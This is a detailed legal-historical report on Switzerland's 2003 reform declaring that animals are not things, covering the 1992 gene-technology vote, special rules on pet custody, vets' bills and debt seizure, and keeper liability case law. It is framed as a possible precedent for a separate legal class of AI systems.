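# Swiss law on animals as a precedent for a separate legal class of AI systems

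## What Switzerland changed in 1992 and in 2003

On 1 April 2003 Switzerland stopped classing animals as things. In Swiss law a thing is a physical object that somebody can own, and until then a dog or a cow had in principle the same place in the Civil Code as a bicycle. Austria had made the change in 1988 and Germany in 1990. Dieudonné (2026) points out in *Deconstructing Thinghood = Constructing Personhood?* that the debate about which entities need a legal status of their own has since widened to rivers, forests, robots and AI systems. For AI, the Swiss case raises the practical question of whether moving AI systems out of the class of things would change who pays when they cause harm, and who controls them.

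The answer depends on liability, custody and enforcement. Liability is the duty to pay for harm. Custody is the right to keep a being or an object and the duty to look after it, which a court may have to assign when a couple with a dog separates. Enforcement means making people obey a rule, through inspectors, prosecutors and courts. On each of these points, Swiss experience with animals can show whether outcomes changed because of the new category or because of a specific rule, a budget or a person entitled to go to court.

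Switzerland changed its law on animals in two steps, first in the constitution in 1992 and then in a different text in 2003. Only the 2003 change dealt with whether animals are things, though popular accounts often mention only the constitutional change.

### Persons and things

Private law governs dealings between private parties, such as contracts, property, family and inheritance. In Switzerland it rests on a division between persons and things. A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can hold rights and duties, own assets, sue and be sued. Things are what persons own. Dieudonné, a doctoral researcher in criminal law at the University of Neuchâtel, traces the division to the Roman *personae* and *res*. She adds that the law protects a thing only indirectly, through its owner's interests or a duty that somebody else bears. The class of persons has grown over time, and not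 always for moral reasons. Lawmakers included companies partly to keep a firm's assets separate from those of the people behind it.

Before 2003, Swiss law treated animals as things. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, described the consequences in an April 2001 message to parliament, *Botschaft zu den Volksinitiativen «für eine bessere Rechtsstellung der Tiere (Tier-Initiative)»*. People could acquire animals as property and had to count them as wealth for tax. Criminal law protected the owner against theft and damage, so injuring a neighbour's dog counted as damaging the neighbour's property. Owners could also be liable for harm their animals did.

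### Protection for animals that were still things

Animals still had some legal protection. In the early 1970s it came mainly from the 25 or so Swiss states, called cantons, only four of which had modern animal protection laws (Graf 2010, *Tierschutz wird zur Bundessache*). Since 1893 the federal constitution had also banned slaughtering animals without first stunning them, which affected Jewish ritual slaughter. On 2 December 1973, 84.0% of voters approved replacing this ban with a general article that made animal protection a federal matter. The ban remained in force as a transitional clause, over the objection of the Swiss Federation of Jewish Communities.

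Parliament then passed the Animal Welfare Act of 1978. It regulated how animals were kept, traded and transported, required a permit for most animal experiments, and prohibited acts such as animal fights, abandonment and the cropping of dogs' ears. A Geneva league against vivisection thought the Act far too lenient and forced a referendum. On 3 December 1978, 81.7% of voters backed the Act (Menzi and Graf 2010, *Da lachen die Hühner*). Apart from slaughter, parliament had argued most fiercely about battery cages for laying hens. The hens remained things in law, but the Act limited how their owners could house them.

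In 2001 the Federal Council reviewed the Animal Welfare Act and the statutes on hunting, fishing and animal disease. It concluded that the classification of animals in property law had no decisive influence on how far protective rules reached, though it thought the classification reflected the basic position of animals in the legal order. This is a government's interpretation of its own laws, but the 1978 Act supports it, because parliament limited what owners could do to their animals without changing the animals' legal classification.

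### The gene technology vote of 17 May 1992

Switzerland's 1992 vote, well known in animal ethics, began as a campaign about human reproduction. In 1985 the magazine *Der Schweizerische Beobachter* launched a popular initiative against abuses of reproductive and gene technology in human beings, targeting surrogate motherhood, sperm banks and embryo experiments. *Volksinitiative «gegen Missbräuche der Fortpflanzungs- und Gentechnologie beim Menschen» und Gegenvorschlag* (Benteli and Hofmann 2025) traces what happened next. The Federal Council agreed with the aim but thought it a mistake to regulate only the human side, and in September 1989 it put forward a counter-proposal that also covered animals and plants. In August 1990 a committee of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, added that the Confederation (the federal state) must take account of the *Würde der Kreatur*,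 the dignity of the creature, when legislating on the genetic material of animals, plants and other organisms. The constitution of the canton of Aargau had contained the phrase since 1980.

The magazine's committee would have preferred a separate vote on animals and plants, but it withdrew its initiative in August 1991, and the counter-proposal went to the voters alone on 17 May 1992. It won 73.8% of the vote, 1,271,052 to 450,635, and carried every canton except Valais. Turnout was 39.2%. Most of the new article dealt with people. It restricted in-vitro fertilisation and prohibited surrogacy, trade in embryos and changes to the human germ line. The Liberal Party opposed the article as too strict, while anti-abortion campaigners, disability organisations and some women's groups opposed it as too permissive. None of the disputes that Benteli and Hofmann record concerned the place of animals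 in private law.

The animal and plant clause is now Article 120 of the 1999 constitution. In droit-bilingue.ch's English version, *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (1999), the Confederation "shall take account of the dignity of living beings" when it legislates on reproductive and genetic material. The French version has "integrity of living organisms" instead, but Dieudonné attaches no weight to the difference.

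The duty to take the dignity of living beings into account applies to the federal state when it makes law about gene technology. It sets no rules for owners, neighbours or divorcing spouses. Human dignity is absolute in Swiss law, but the dignity of living beings can give way to a weightier interest if no milder measure would achieve the same result. Legal scholars read the principle as reaching beyond gene technology, and in 2005 parliament built it into a revised Animal Welfare Act. Even on that wider reading, Dieudonné notes, animals have no personhood or rights of their own, but are objects whose own interests count.

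### A civil law reform fails

Three months after the vote, on 24 August 1992, National Councillor François Loeb filed a parliamentary initiative called "Tier keine Sache" ("Animals not things"). He wanted Swiss legislation to stop treating animals as things and to place them in a category between objects and human beings. In December 1993 his colleague Suzette Sandoz made a more modest proposal, which the National Council's legal affairs committee summarised in *Wirbeltiere. Gesetzliche Bestimmungen* (1994). She argued that animals were plainly not persons but, as living things, were not just any objects either, so the property chapters of the Civil Code should contain special provisions for them where needed, for instance on lost animals. She saw no need to change criminal law or the rules on liability. Her proposal would have created special rules for animals without a new legal class,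 whereas Loeb wanted both.

Parliament merged the two. A consultation in 1998 went well, the committee approved a draft by 18 votes to none with two abstentions, and the Federal Council supported it in principle. But on 13 December 1999, the National Council refused by 73 votes to 58 to debate the bill. Caspar Baader of the Swiss People's Party had moved the rejection. According to Dieudonné, Baader argued that a hybrid status would create legal uncertainty and a division between pets and farm animals. An attempt to reopen the matter three days later failed by six votes. The animal law foundation TIR, which had worked on the project since its own founding, reported widespread consternation in its *Jahresbericht 1999* (1999).

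On 22 December Dick Marty, a member of the Council of States (the chamber that represents the cantons), filed the rejected text again, this time as a finished draft bill. In the autumn of 2000 his chamber voted 30 to 3 to take it up.

### Two popular initiatives and the government's reply

Animal protection groups had meanwhile turned to popular initiatives. A Swiss federal popular initiative needs 100,000 valid signatures to force a national vote, and it can change only the constitution, not the Civil Code. Anyone who wanted to reform private law this way therefore had to propose a constitutional article, whether or not the reform belonged in the constitution.

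The Animal Initiative (*Tier-Initiative*), filed on 17 August 2000 with 140,708 valid signatures, would have added an Article 79a stating that animals are not things but sentient living beings, and that the Confederation determines their legal status, in particular in civil, criminal and administrative law. The Franz Weber Foundation filed the rival initiative, "Tiere sind keine Sachen!" ("Animals are not things!"), on 16 November 2000 with 108,526 valid signatures. Despite its title, its text did not mention things. It would have obliged people to take account of animals' dignity, sensations and capacity for pain, and required the legislature to define special rights for animals and to appoint suitable lawyers to represent them.

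The Federal Council agreed with the central aim of both but recommended rejecting them. Its main objection was that the change belonged in a statute, not the constitution. Switzerland regulates property by ordinary statute, and the constitution contains only broad guarantees in this field, such as the protection of ownership. Adding one detail of property law would give it disproportionate weight. Parliament already had the power to make the change by statute, and Marty's bill was in progress. The Federal Council also objected to the provision on appointed lawyers, because rules of procedure belonged in statutes and a nationwide obligation would restrict the cantons' right to organise their own courts and authorities.

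The weakness in this reasoning is that Parliament had also held the power in December 1999, and the National Council had declined to use it. The Federal Council replied that one failed bill did not justify rewriting the constitution, which was easier to accept because a new bill was already in committee. The signatures presumably helped to keep that bill moving. According to Dieudonné, some members of parliament worried openly that reopening the question would teach citizens to use initiatives as leverage.

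In its 2001 message, the government also considered what a change of category could do by itself. If voters had accepted the Animal Initiative, the existing federal statutes would have stayed in force and continued to bind courts and authorities, so the new sentence would have had little effect until parliament rewrote the Civil Code. The government conceded that the sentence might have some direct effect between private parties in the meantime, and that courts would then have to interpret the old statutes in its light, but it thought the extent of that effect was unclear.

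The Federal Council did not expect much from merely stating in a statute that animals are not things. Germany had done so in 1990, adding a default clause under which the rules on things continue to apply to animals unless the law provides otherwise. The Federal Council drew on an expert opinion from the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law and found that the German declaration had so far had no effect on legal practice. Germany's simultaneous changes to the law of damages and debt collection had mattered more. Austria's declaration had apparently had no immediate effects either. The default clause did resolve a puzzle that troubled legal purists, how anyone could own a "non-thing", because the law of ownership continued to apply.

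### The statute of 2002

The legal affairs committee of the Council of States approved a revised Marty bill by 12 votes to none in January 2002 and offered it as an indirect counter-proposal, a statute that meets an initiative's demand without amending the constitution. Its report, *Les animaux dans l'ordre juridique suisse* (2002), shows little agreement on what the central article did. In the 1998 consultation, nine cantons had favoured a version that created no new legal category, while six cantons and every animal protection organisation wanted an express separation of animals from things. The bill adopted the second group's wording, and Marty's initiative had, by the committee's own summary, sought to make animals a separate category. Yet the committee described the article as "essentially declaratory", denied that it created a new category, and expected the law to go on treating animals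 like things.

Parliament passed the amendment on 4 October 2002. Besides the declaration and a default clause, it contained special rules on matters such as pet custody and vets' bills, which the Federal Office of Justice lists in *The status of animals*. The Weber foundation's initiative was no longer pending by the end of that year. On 21 January 2003 all seven members of the Animal Initiative's committee signed its withdrawal. The Federal Council then called off the vote, according to the Bundeskanzlei's notice, *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «für eine bessere Rechtsstellung der Tiere (Tier-Initiative)»* (2003), and the Swiss people never voted on whether animals are things.

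### The common account and its mistake

A 2016 article in Le News, an English-language Swiss news site, gives the usual account. It correctly reports the 1992 vote, quotes the paragraph of Article 120 on the dignity of living beings, and acknowledges that the clause concerns only gene technology. It then claims that the clause has wider consequences because its wording refers to animals "as beings rather than things".

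The 1992 constitutional amendment concerned gene technology and did not reclassify animals. The sentence describing animals as sentient living beings comes from the Animal Initiative of 2000 and never entered the constitution. An ordinary statute, in force since April 2003, changed the legal class of animals. *Tierschutzrecht für alle Tiere* (2026), in the Swiss magazine Zeitlupe, correctly attributes the change to the Civil Code.

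The wording of Article 120 is enough to rule out the popular reading that it took animals out of the law of things. Its "living beings" include plants and other organisms, so on that reading wheat and baker's yeast would also have stopped being things. The record after the vote points the same way. Loeb would hardly have needed an initiative called "Animals not things" in August 1992 if voters had settled the matter in May, and nine years after that vote the Federal Council still told parliament that animals counted as things under the civil law in force. When a later initiative again proposed a constitutional clause on the legal status of animals, the government called it unnecessary because statute had already dealt with the point, in a message published on Fedlex (2008), the federal law portal.

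## The 2003 Civil Code amendment, rule by rule

The amendment that took animals out of the class of things changed four statutes: the Civil Code, the Code of Obligations (which covers contracts and damages), the Criminal Code, and the law on debt collection and bankruptcy. Its text, *Zivilgesetzbuch Obligationenrecht Strafgesetzbuch Bundesgesetz über Schuldbetreibung und Konkurs (Grundsatzartikel Tiere)* (Bundesversammlung, the Swiss parliament, 2002), is four pages long. Only two sentences deal with the legal category itself, and most of the rest consists of special rules.

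### Article 641a

Article 641a of the Civil Code has two paragraphs. The first reads "Animals are not things." The second applies the provisions on things to animals wherever no special rule exists. Parliament placed the article in the part of the Code on ownership, straight after the general article on what an owner may do and under the same heading, "Content of ownership".

Because of the default clause, very little changed for most animals. A farmer still sells a calf under an ordinary contract of sale, and the buyer becomes its owner. Owners may still send a healthy pig to slaughter, because they may dispose of their property and the amendment contains no special rule on killing. The limits on slaughter, such as the duty to stun the animal first, come from animal protection law, which already applied when animals were legally things. Carcasses arguably still count as things. In 2001,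 the Federal Council interpreted the similar sentence in the Animal Initiative as covering only living animals, so that dead animals and their parts could still be treated as things.

In Germany, the Bundestag's legal affairs committee concluded that declaring "Animals are not things" made a default clause necessary, so that people could go on dealing in animals (*Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses*, 1990). The German government's draft had only placed animals under the special protection of the law, but the committee preferred the declaration, partly on the model of the Austrian Code.

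The committee also worried about criminal law. Courts may not extend a criminal statute to convict someone of conduct outside its terms. Theft means taking a movable thing, so once animals stopped being things, somebody who stole a dog could have argued that he had committed no theft. The German committee thought that the default clause closed this gap, because the statute itself then extended the rules on things to animals. The Social Democrats were less sure and did not rule out problems in individual cases. The Swiss parliament settled the point with a matching clause in Article 110 of the Criminal Code: where a provision depends on the concept of a thing, it applies correspondingly to animals. This clause stopped the declaration in the Civil Code from removing the protection animals already had as somebody's property, but gave them no new protection.

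### The special rules and the animals they cover

Six of the special rules apply only to pets. The amendment has no word for pets, so each of these rules describes them as animals that people keep in the domestic sphere and not for investment or profit.

| Provision | Effect since April 2003 | Animals covered |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Art. 482(4) | A gift to an animal in a will obliges the recipients of the estate to care for it | All |
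| Civil Code, Art. 651a | In a dispute between co-owners, the court chooses the better home | Pets only |
| Civil Code, Art. 720a | A finder must tell the owner or report the find | All |
| Civil Code, Arts. 722(1bis) and 728(1bis) | A finder or good-faith possessor becomes the owner after two months | Pets only |
| Civil Code, Art. 722(1ter) | A shelter may rehome a found animal after two months | No express limit to pets |
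| Code of Obligations, Art. 42(3) | Vets' bills can count as damage even above the animal's value | Pets only |
| Code of Obligations, Art. 43(1bis) | The court may take sentimental value into account | Pets only |
| Criminal Code, Art. 110 | Provisions on things apply correspondingly | All |
| Debt collection law, Art. 92 | Creditors cannot seize the animal | Pets only |

In *20 Jahre-Jubiläum* (2023), a lecture for the amendment's twentieth anniversary, Peter V. Kunz, a professor of business law at the University of Bern, sorts these rules by the interests they serve. He says the rules on wills and custody favour the animal directly. Others protect finders, owners or debtors, and the animal benefits at most indirectly. He finds the choice of topics somewhat arbitrary, since parliament left out animals in rented flats and at the workplace.

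An animal cannot inherit, because only a legal person can own assets. Under the rule on wills, if somebody leaves money to an animal, the gift now counts as an instruction to look after the animal properly.

Anyone who finds a lost animal must notify its owner or, if the owner is unknown, report the find to an office that each canton must designate. Finders who fail to report risk a fine. If nobody claims a lost pet, the finder becomes its owner after two months, compared with five years for other lost property. The former owner can reclaim the pet during those two months, which the Federal Office of Justice's English summary misleadingly presents as a deadline for the finder to return it. A shelter can rehome an animal two months after the finder gave it up for good. Parliament weakened the owner's position to settle a stray's future sooner.

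The ban on seizing pets for debt probably changed little. In its February 2002 reply to the legal affairs committee of the Council of States, the Federal Council accepted the rule but expected it to rarely apply, since pets are hard to sell at a forced sale and officials seldom seized them anyway. Germany had already exempted household animals worth up to 500 marks when its law still classed animals as things. It removed the limit in 1990, though a creditor could still have a valuable animal seized in cases of hardship. The Swiss clause has no such exception. Kunz thinks the clause is mainly about the competing interests of creditors and debtors, and he does not want debtors to hide their wealth in expensive animals. In his view, racehorses, koi carp and pedigree cats can count as investments, which the ban does not cover, even if their owners are fond of them.

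### A 200-franc dog and a dairy cow

Suppose a careless driver hits a mongrel with a market value of 200 francs, and the vet charges 4,000 francs to treat it. The driver is fully liable, and the parties disagree only about the amount of damages.

Swiss courts measure damage by comparing the victim's wealth after the event with what it would have been otherwise. The owner of a damaged object normally receives the cost of repair, or only the object's value if repair would cost more than that. Before 2003, a court applying this rule strictly would have awarded the dog's owner 200 francs and left the owner to pay the other 3,800.

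It is less clear whether courts would have been so strict. The committee of the Council of States maintained that the law already allowed compensation above an animal's value, but it cited no authority, as Christine Chappuis, a law professor in Geneva, points out in *Les nouvelles dispositions de responsabilité civile sur les animaux* (2005). She thinks that the old law did not rule out such compensation, though a rigid reading would have. Some insurers were apparently already paying it. Eveline Schneider Kayasseh, who wrote her doctoral thesis on the subject, notes in *Damages for the Injuring or Killing of an Animal in Swiss Law* that some scholars expected courts to be generous, but there were no officially reported cases. The amendment may have given some owners a legal claim to compensation that insurers had been paying voluntarily.

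Since 2003 the owner can claim the 4,000 francs under Article 42(3) if the amount is appropriate. The judge asks whether a reasonable owner would have spent the money if they had to pay the bill personally. The claim does not fail merely because the bill is twenty times the dog's value. The dog's age and health matter, and Chappuis gives the example of an already ill ten-year-old Afghan hound, whose treatment might well be disproportionate. The treatment must also be necessary and connected with the accident, according to ProTier's *Welche rechtlichen Ansprüche habe ich wenn mein Tier* (2012).

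The owner may also receive something for the dog's sentimental value under Article 43(1bis). Some scholars would limit this payment to cases where the animal dies, because they think parliament meant to compensate grief. Chappuis objects that the text covers an animal's "injury or death" in all three official languages. On her reading, if the dog remained disabled or died despite treatment, the owner could recover both the vet's bill and a sum for sentimental value. If the dog died at once, there would be no vet's bill, and Schneider Kayasseh would add the sentimental value to the 200 francs a replacement would cost.

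If the injured animal were a dairy cow instead of the dog, with the same bill of 4,000 francs and a market value of 3,000 francs, the farmer would recover 3,000 francs under the ordinary rule, both before and after 2003, and nothing for sentimental value. Cows, like dogs, stopped being things in law in 2003, but neither damages rule covers this cow because the farmer keeps her for profit.

Members of parliament saw that it would sometimes be hard to tell whether an animal was kept for affection or for economic use. One asked about a cow that a farmer keeps in the herd for her fine horns after she stops giving milk, and about a ewe that a breeder keeps until her natural death. Federal Councillor Ruth Metzler, whose department was responsible for the bill, replied that judges could decide in each case which motive was stronger.

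The farmer might recover more of the cow's vet bill in Germany. The German rule refers to "animals" without qualification. Some commentators confine it to pets, but others apply it to dairy cows too and let the strength of the owner's attachment influence the amount. Both countries' laws contain the sentence "Animals are not things", so any difference in the farmer's compensation would come from the wording of the damages rule.

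### Who keeps the dog

If co-owners cannot agree, the court orders a physical division of the thing under the general rule in Article 651 (droit-bilingue.ch, *Swiss Civil Code*, 1907). If that would greatly reduce its value, the court orders an auction, either public or between the co-owners. Taken literally, a couple fighting over a dog would have to bid for it. Under Article 651a, the court instead gives sole ownership to the party who can offer the pet better conditions for its welfare. It may order that party to compensate the other, and can decide where the animal lives in the meantime.

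The test applies only to jointly owned animals. The Federal Council preferred this version because a wider one would have let a judge give a pet owned by one spouse alone to the other, which it called a private-law expropriation. A dog that one partner brought into the marriage, inherited or received as a gift therefore stays with that partner, even if the other would look after it better (Zeitlupe's *Die Zuteilung von Tieren im Scheidungsfall*, 2017). Dogs kept mainly for breeding income follow the rules for ordinary objects (Schweizer Hunde Magazin's *Scheidungshund*, 2012).

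Judges look mainly at who has the time, organisation and money to care for the animal. The same criteria apply to unmarried couples and to flatmates who own a pet together, according to 20 Minuten's *Ex-Partner kämpfen mit Verträgen um Haustiere* (2019). In a ruling on separating spouses, excerpted by the legal database Omnilex, the court preferred the spouse who could look after the animal and keep it in its usual living conditions over the one who would get more use out of it. The court likened pets to cars and televisions, which can also have sentimental or entertainment value, and held that none of them were household objects in the strict sense. It also mentioned visiting rights, citing a 1998 legal commentary, so at least one Swiss scholar had considered visits to a pet while animals were still things in law.

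Few of these disputes end in a judgment. Kunz reports that divorcing couples usually settle them by agreement, which can also cover visits, upkeep and future vets' bills.

The German reform of 1990, which declared that animals are not things, included no custody rule of this kind. When a separated wife in Munich wanted at least one of the couple's two dogs, she applied for them as household goods, and the court rejected her application in January 2019 (Amtsgericht München's *Verweigerte Hundeteilung*, 2019).

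### The mare in the trailer

The main Swiss precedent on vets' bills and sentimental value is the Federal Supreme Court's judgment of 19 September 2017, which LawInside summarises in *Un cheval est-il un animal vivant en milieu domestique ?* A collision between two cars on a motorway injured a mare in a trailer behind one of them. Her owners had no stable of their own and kept her at one six kilometres from their home, where one of them looked after her every day. Because the other car was foreign, they sued the Swiss insurers' bureau that handles such claims. Their claim included almost 83,000 francs for treatment, sentimental value and the mare's loss in market value. She had been worth about 17,500 francs before the accident.

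The owners won at first, then lost after the bureau appealed. Both sides accepted that the owners did not keep the mare for profit. They disagreed over whether an animal six kilometres away lived in the domestic sphere.

The Federal Supreme Court decided that she did. It noted that the Italian text of the law refers to *animali domestici*, domestic animals, which would certainly include a riding horse. The preparatory papers stated that a pet could live in a stable, and if physical closeness were decisive, only animals inside the owner's house would qualify. The court also relied on the purpose of the reform. Since animals no longer counted as things, the emotional bond mattered more than distance, which was relevant only because regular contact requires an animal to be within reach. A leisure horse therefore qualifies if its keeper or the keeper's family provides its daily care.

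The court sent the case back to the district court without fixing a sum. Estimates of sentimental value are therefore vague. In Zeitlupe's *Schadenersatz bei Heimtieren?* (2025), Christine Künzli of the foundation TIR considers high four-figure sums conceivable where the bond is very close, as with an elderly person living alone with a pet or a family whose children love the dog. The animal's market value plays no part. She cites no award of that size, and her figure is best read as an advocate's estimate. Parliament expected modest sums. Metzler assured members that Switzerland would not have "American conditions", and another speaker did not want to pay a neighbour for grief because his tomcat had attacked a favourite goldfish.

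The ruling affects farmers who board other people's horses. According to BauernZeitung's *Emotionen können für Landwirte bei Pensionspferden teuer werden* (2021), these horses count as pets if the owner keeps them mainly for pleasure, whereas the law does not recognize sentimental value for livestock or for many breeding and sport horses.

### What the declaration added

In 2001 the Federal Council concluded that the German declaration, unlike the damages and debt rules passed with it, had changed nothing in practice. The rules on things still applied to animals, so the declaration gave German courts no reason to decide cases differently. A case about an injured mare on JUSLINE, an Austrian legal website, fits this account. The litigants and the lower courts argued over whether Austria's special rule on treatment costs also covered the cost of stabling her.

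German opponents had predicted this in 1990. The Social Democrats in the Bundestag committee called most of the bill declaratory and thought it contradictory to announce that animals were not things and then have judges apply the law of things to them anyway. They also said the courts had already practically solved the problem of vets' bills, though the governing parties replied that the case law was not uniform. The Greens also objected, but they wanted animals to hold rights, with people acting as their trustees and animal protection organisations able to sue.

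Taking animals out of the class of things was neither necessary nor sufficient for owners to be compensated for an animal's sentimental value. Germany took animals out of that class in 1990, but the German committee of that year saw no reason to compensate mere affection for a dead animal, and German law did not do so when Chappuis wrote in 2005. France still listed animals among movable goods in its Civil Code in 2001, yet its courts have compensated owners for the emotional harm of losing an animal since a much-criticised 1962 decision about a horse.

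The new rule on vets' bills lets pet owners recover reasonable treatment costs even when they exceed the animal's value. The committee of the Council of States stressed that the rule doesn't exclude the same principle for damaged objects. Chappuis infers that an object's value was never an absolute ceiling on repair costs, so parliament could also have written this rule without changing how the law classifies pets.

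It is also doubtful that the amendment created a separate class. The committee denied that it did, but a month later the Federal Council wrote that the article reflected animals' status as a special legal category. Schneider Kayasseh agrees with the committee. She argues that animals remain personal property and that the article states only what they are not, probably because some interest groups feared that animals would become legal persons. Kunz calls animals "atypical things". He writes that reformers tried for a long time to create a new legal category for animals but never succeeded, and that the amendment parliament passed in 2002 was a qualified step away from classifying animals as things.

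The case for the declaration rests on how judges and lawmakers might use it. In 1990 the German governing parties hoped such a declaration would send a signal and sharpen people's sense of responsibility towards animals. Schneider Kayasseh considers it a remarkable achievement in itself, though she criticises the drafting. The Federal Supreme Court's judgment on the mare is the best evidence that the declaration can affect a result, since the judges used the change of status as a reason to read the pet formula broadly. But they had other reasons, and they were interpreting special rules without which the owners would have had no claim to sentimental value. They also left open whether the same words should have a narrower meaning in debt collection, where creditors have an interest in a horse worth 17,500 francs.

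Kunz warns against underestimating the symbolic effect. He thinks parliament could realistically extend the special rules occasionally, perhaps to tenancies and workplaces, but he does not expect it to give animals legal capacity. He also argues that judges and officials should resolve doubts in the animal's favour when interpreting the law, a method he calls *in dubio pro animali*. In 2023, twenty years after the amendment came into force, he was still hoping that courts and veterinary offices would adopt this method.

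## Who pays when an animal causes harm

Under Article 56 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, the keeper of an animal pays for the harm it does unless he proves that he took all due care in keeping and supervising it, or that the damage would have happened even if he had (*The Code of Obligations*, 1911, English text at droit-bilingue.ch). This reverses the burden of proof in ordinary fault liability, where the victim has to prove that somebody was careless.

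### The keeper

The keeper is usually the owner, but ownership is not decisive. In 1967 a woman joined a group ride near St Gallen on a hired horse. It shied, backed away and kicked another rider, breaking his lower leg. He sued both the woman and the stable's owner. In *BGE 104 II 23* (1978), the Federal Supreme Court held that she alone was the keeper at the time of the accident. The owner stabled the horse, had it fed and earned money from it, but the woman was an experienced rider who had ridden and groomed it for two weeks and had actual control of it during the ride.

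The court reasoned that animals call for precautions because their own behaviour can become dangerous, and that only a person with power over an animal can be expected to take them. It also noted that keepers usually benefit from the animal, but it treated control as decisive.

Briefly controlling an animal does not always make someone its keeper. According to Schweizer Hunde Magazin's *Wann haftet man für seinen Hund* (2021), a neighbour who minds a dog for a few hours is only the owner's helper, and the owner answers for the neighbour's mistakes as if they were his own. Couples can be joint keepers, and then the victim can claim the full sum from either (Beobachter's *Wenn Tiere durchgehen*, 2020).

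### What the victim must prove

The victim must prove the harm and show that the animal's behaviour caused it, but the animal need not have touched anyone. In December 2012, a leashed dog lunged out from behind an advertising board, barking and showing its teeth. A passer-by about five metres away took fright, fell and broke a pubic bone. In *BO.2016.8* (2017), the Kantonsgericht St.Gallen (the cantonal court) found that the dog had caused the fall, even though the ground may have been icy in places.

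A claim under Article 56 needs more than a guess about the cause. Omnilex's *Animal keeper liability and causation under Art. 56 CO* describes a claim that failed because nobody could establish how the injured person had fallen or whether the animal had touched them. Article 56 also does not cover diseases that an animal spreads, for which the victim has to prove fault.

### Proving due care

To avoid liability, the keeper must prove that he took every measure that was objectively necessary in the circumstances. Doing what people usually do is not enough, and he is liable if any doubt remains. A "beware of the dog" sign on the garden gate does not free the keeper from liability if the dog bites (Zeitlupe's *Wer haftet wofür*, 2015). In the bakery case, an experienced friend of the keeper was holding the dog and pulled it back at once. But the court found the care insufficient because the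 dog, recently taken from a shelter, was known to react aggressively to people and could still lunge at them.

The burden of proof alone can decide a case, as the Bundesgericht's decision *4A_25/2021* shows. In October 2013 a brewery's horse shied while pulling a carriage, probably at a manure crane beside the road. The driver turned the carriage round, but the horse bolted a few metres later and he fell off. The carriage hit a bicycle trailer carrying a five-month-old girl, who suffered severe head injuries. She sued the driver and the brewery for 45,913.70 francs, which was part of her claim.

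An expert found no fault in how the driver had made the turn or in what he did after the horse bolted, but could not tell how he had held the reins in the few metres between. The driver was an employee and not the keeper, so the girl had to prove that he had been careless, and her claim against him failed. The evidence about him was the same in her claim against the brewery, but the brewery was the keeper and had to prove that he had been careful. An appeal court excused the brewery because nobody had accused the driver of mishandling the reins. The Federal Supreme Court disagreed because the brewery should have cleared up the doubt and had not even put further questions to the expert.

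Keepers sometimes avoid liability. In *Horse owner and driver liability after road collision*, a case reported by Omnilex, a horse bolted after its experienced handler slipped on ice, and the court accepted that the keeper had taken due care. Beobachter, a consumer magazine, describes a horse that broke out of its pasture in August 2013 and collided with a motorcyclist, who spent almost a year and a half in hospital and remains paralysed on one side. The keeper had strung his electric fence lower than the recommended 140 centimetres, which the court considered careless. But it concluded that the horse would have escaped over a fence of the proper height too, because cows had apparently got into the pasture overnight and panicked it. The motorcyclist received nothing and had to pay the keeper's legal costs.

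His lawyer told the magazine that this was not an isolated case. Christine Künzli of TIR said in the same article that, in her experience, courts are very reluctant to accept the defence. Neither gave figures. The reported cases suggest that keepers find it hard to prove due care, but even a careless keeper can avoid liability if the court believes more care would not have prevented the harm.

Cat keepers do not have to supervise an outdoor cat constantly, because that would be disproportionate. A neighbour whose car a cat has scratched therefore normally bears the loss (Zeitlupe's *Kratzer auf dem Autodach*, 2026).

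A keeper who has to pay can sometimes recover the money from someone else. Article 56 allows this if another person, or another person's animal, provoked the animal. Somebody who takes in a dog for longer than a few hours can also recover from an owner who concealed what he knew about the behaviour that led to the harm. When a horse and a car collide, the horse's keeper often bears a third of the damage and the driver two thirds, because the car poses the greater risk.

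### A dog bite at New Year

Shortly after midnight on 1 January 2003, an innkeeper in the canton of St Gallen brought his shepherd cross into the bar to celebrate the new year with his wife and a family friend. The dog ran loose and lay down between the innkeeper and the friend. When the friend tried to stroke it from behind, it bit her in the face. She spent a week in hospital with an infected wound and then sued.

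Kantonsgericht St.Gallen's *BZ.2005.118* (2006) applies Article 56 step by step. The innkeeper was clearly the keeper. He first argued that the dog's paw had hit the woman's face by accident, but the hospital reports described bite wounds, so she had proved the cause of her injury. The remaining question was his defence, which the district court had accepted, finding that the dog was at his feet and had never caused trouble. That court had ordered the woman to pay about 16,000 francs in costs.

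The cantonal court reversed this. A witness had seen the dog racing around the bar, where it was not used to guests, and it had bitten another dog some months earlier. The innkeeper's own argument also counted against him. He had said the woman was to blame because she knew the dog reacted badly to alcohol, which meant that he knew it too and had still let it loose among people who had been drinking. He should at least have held it by the collar.

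The court halved the woman's compensation for financial loss because of her own conduct. She kept dogs herself, she had been drinking, and the innkeeper's wife had just warned her about the dog and alcohol. The court also took her fault into account when it set the sum for pain and distress, for which she had asked 5,000 francs.

| Item | Francs |
|---|---|
| Housework she could not do (16 uninsured days at 50 francs) | 800.00 |
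| Dog sitter during her hospital stay | 200.00 |
| Her share of the treatment costs | 598.10 |
| Proven financial loss | 1,598.10 |
| Half of that loss | 799.05 |
| Pain and distress | 2,000.00 |
| Total the innkeeper owed | 2,799.05 |

She also claimed travel costs and lost wages, but she could not prove them.

### Why the 2003 amendment made no difference

The bite happened three months before Swiss law stopped classing animals as things, and the court ruled more than three years afterwards. The change did not affect the case because parliament had not amended Article 56, which covers keeper liability. The text on droit-bilingue.ch records only one amendment to the article, the repeal of its third paragraph by the 1986 hunting act. The Federal Office of Justice does not include keeper liability in its list of what the 2003 reform changed. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court required the same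 proof from the brewery as it had from keepers before the reform.

Article 56 refers to an animal and its keeper. It does not mention things or owners, and the stable owner in the 1978 case was not liable although he owned Globus. *Teilrevision des Obligationenrechts (Haftung für gefährliche Hunde)* (2007), a report on dangerous dogs by the Eidg. Justiz- und Polizeidepartement, points out that Swiss law applies the same form of liability to employers for their staff and to heads of households for the children living with them. Employees and children are legal persons, but like dogs and horses, they act on their own while somebody else is responsible for supervising them.

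In other countries, too, a keeper's liability does not depend on whether the law classes animals as things. Austria and Germany both stopped classing them that way. Any keeper in Austria can avoid liability by proving due care, much as in Switzerland, but in Germany this defence is available only to people who keep domestic animals for their work or income, not to pet owners. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the German Federal Court of Justice upheld this difference in 2009 because farmers depend on their animals for a living. In France, where animals were still classed as movable goods, keepers could avoid liability only by showing force majeure or gross fault by the victim or a third party.

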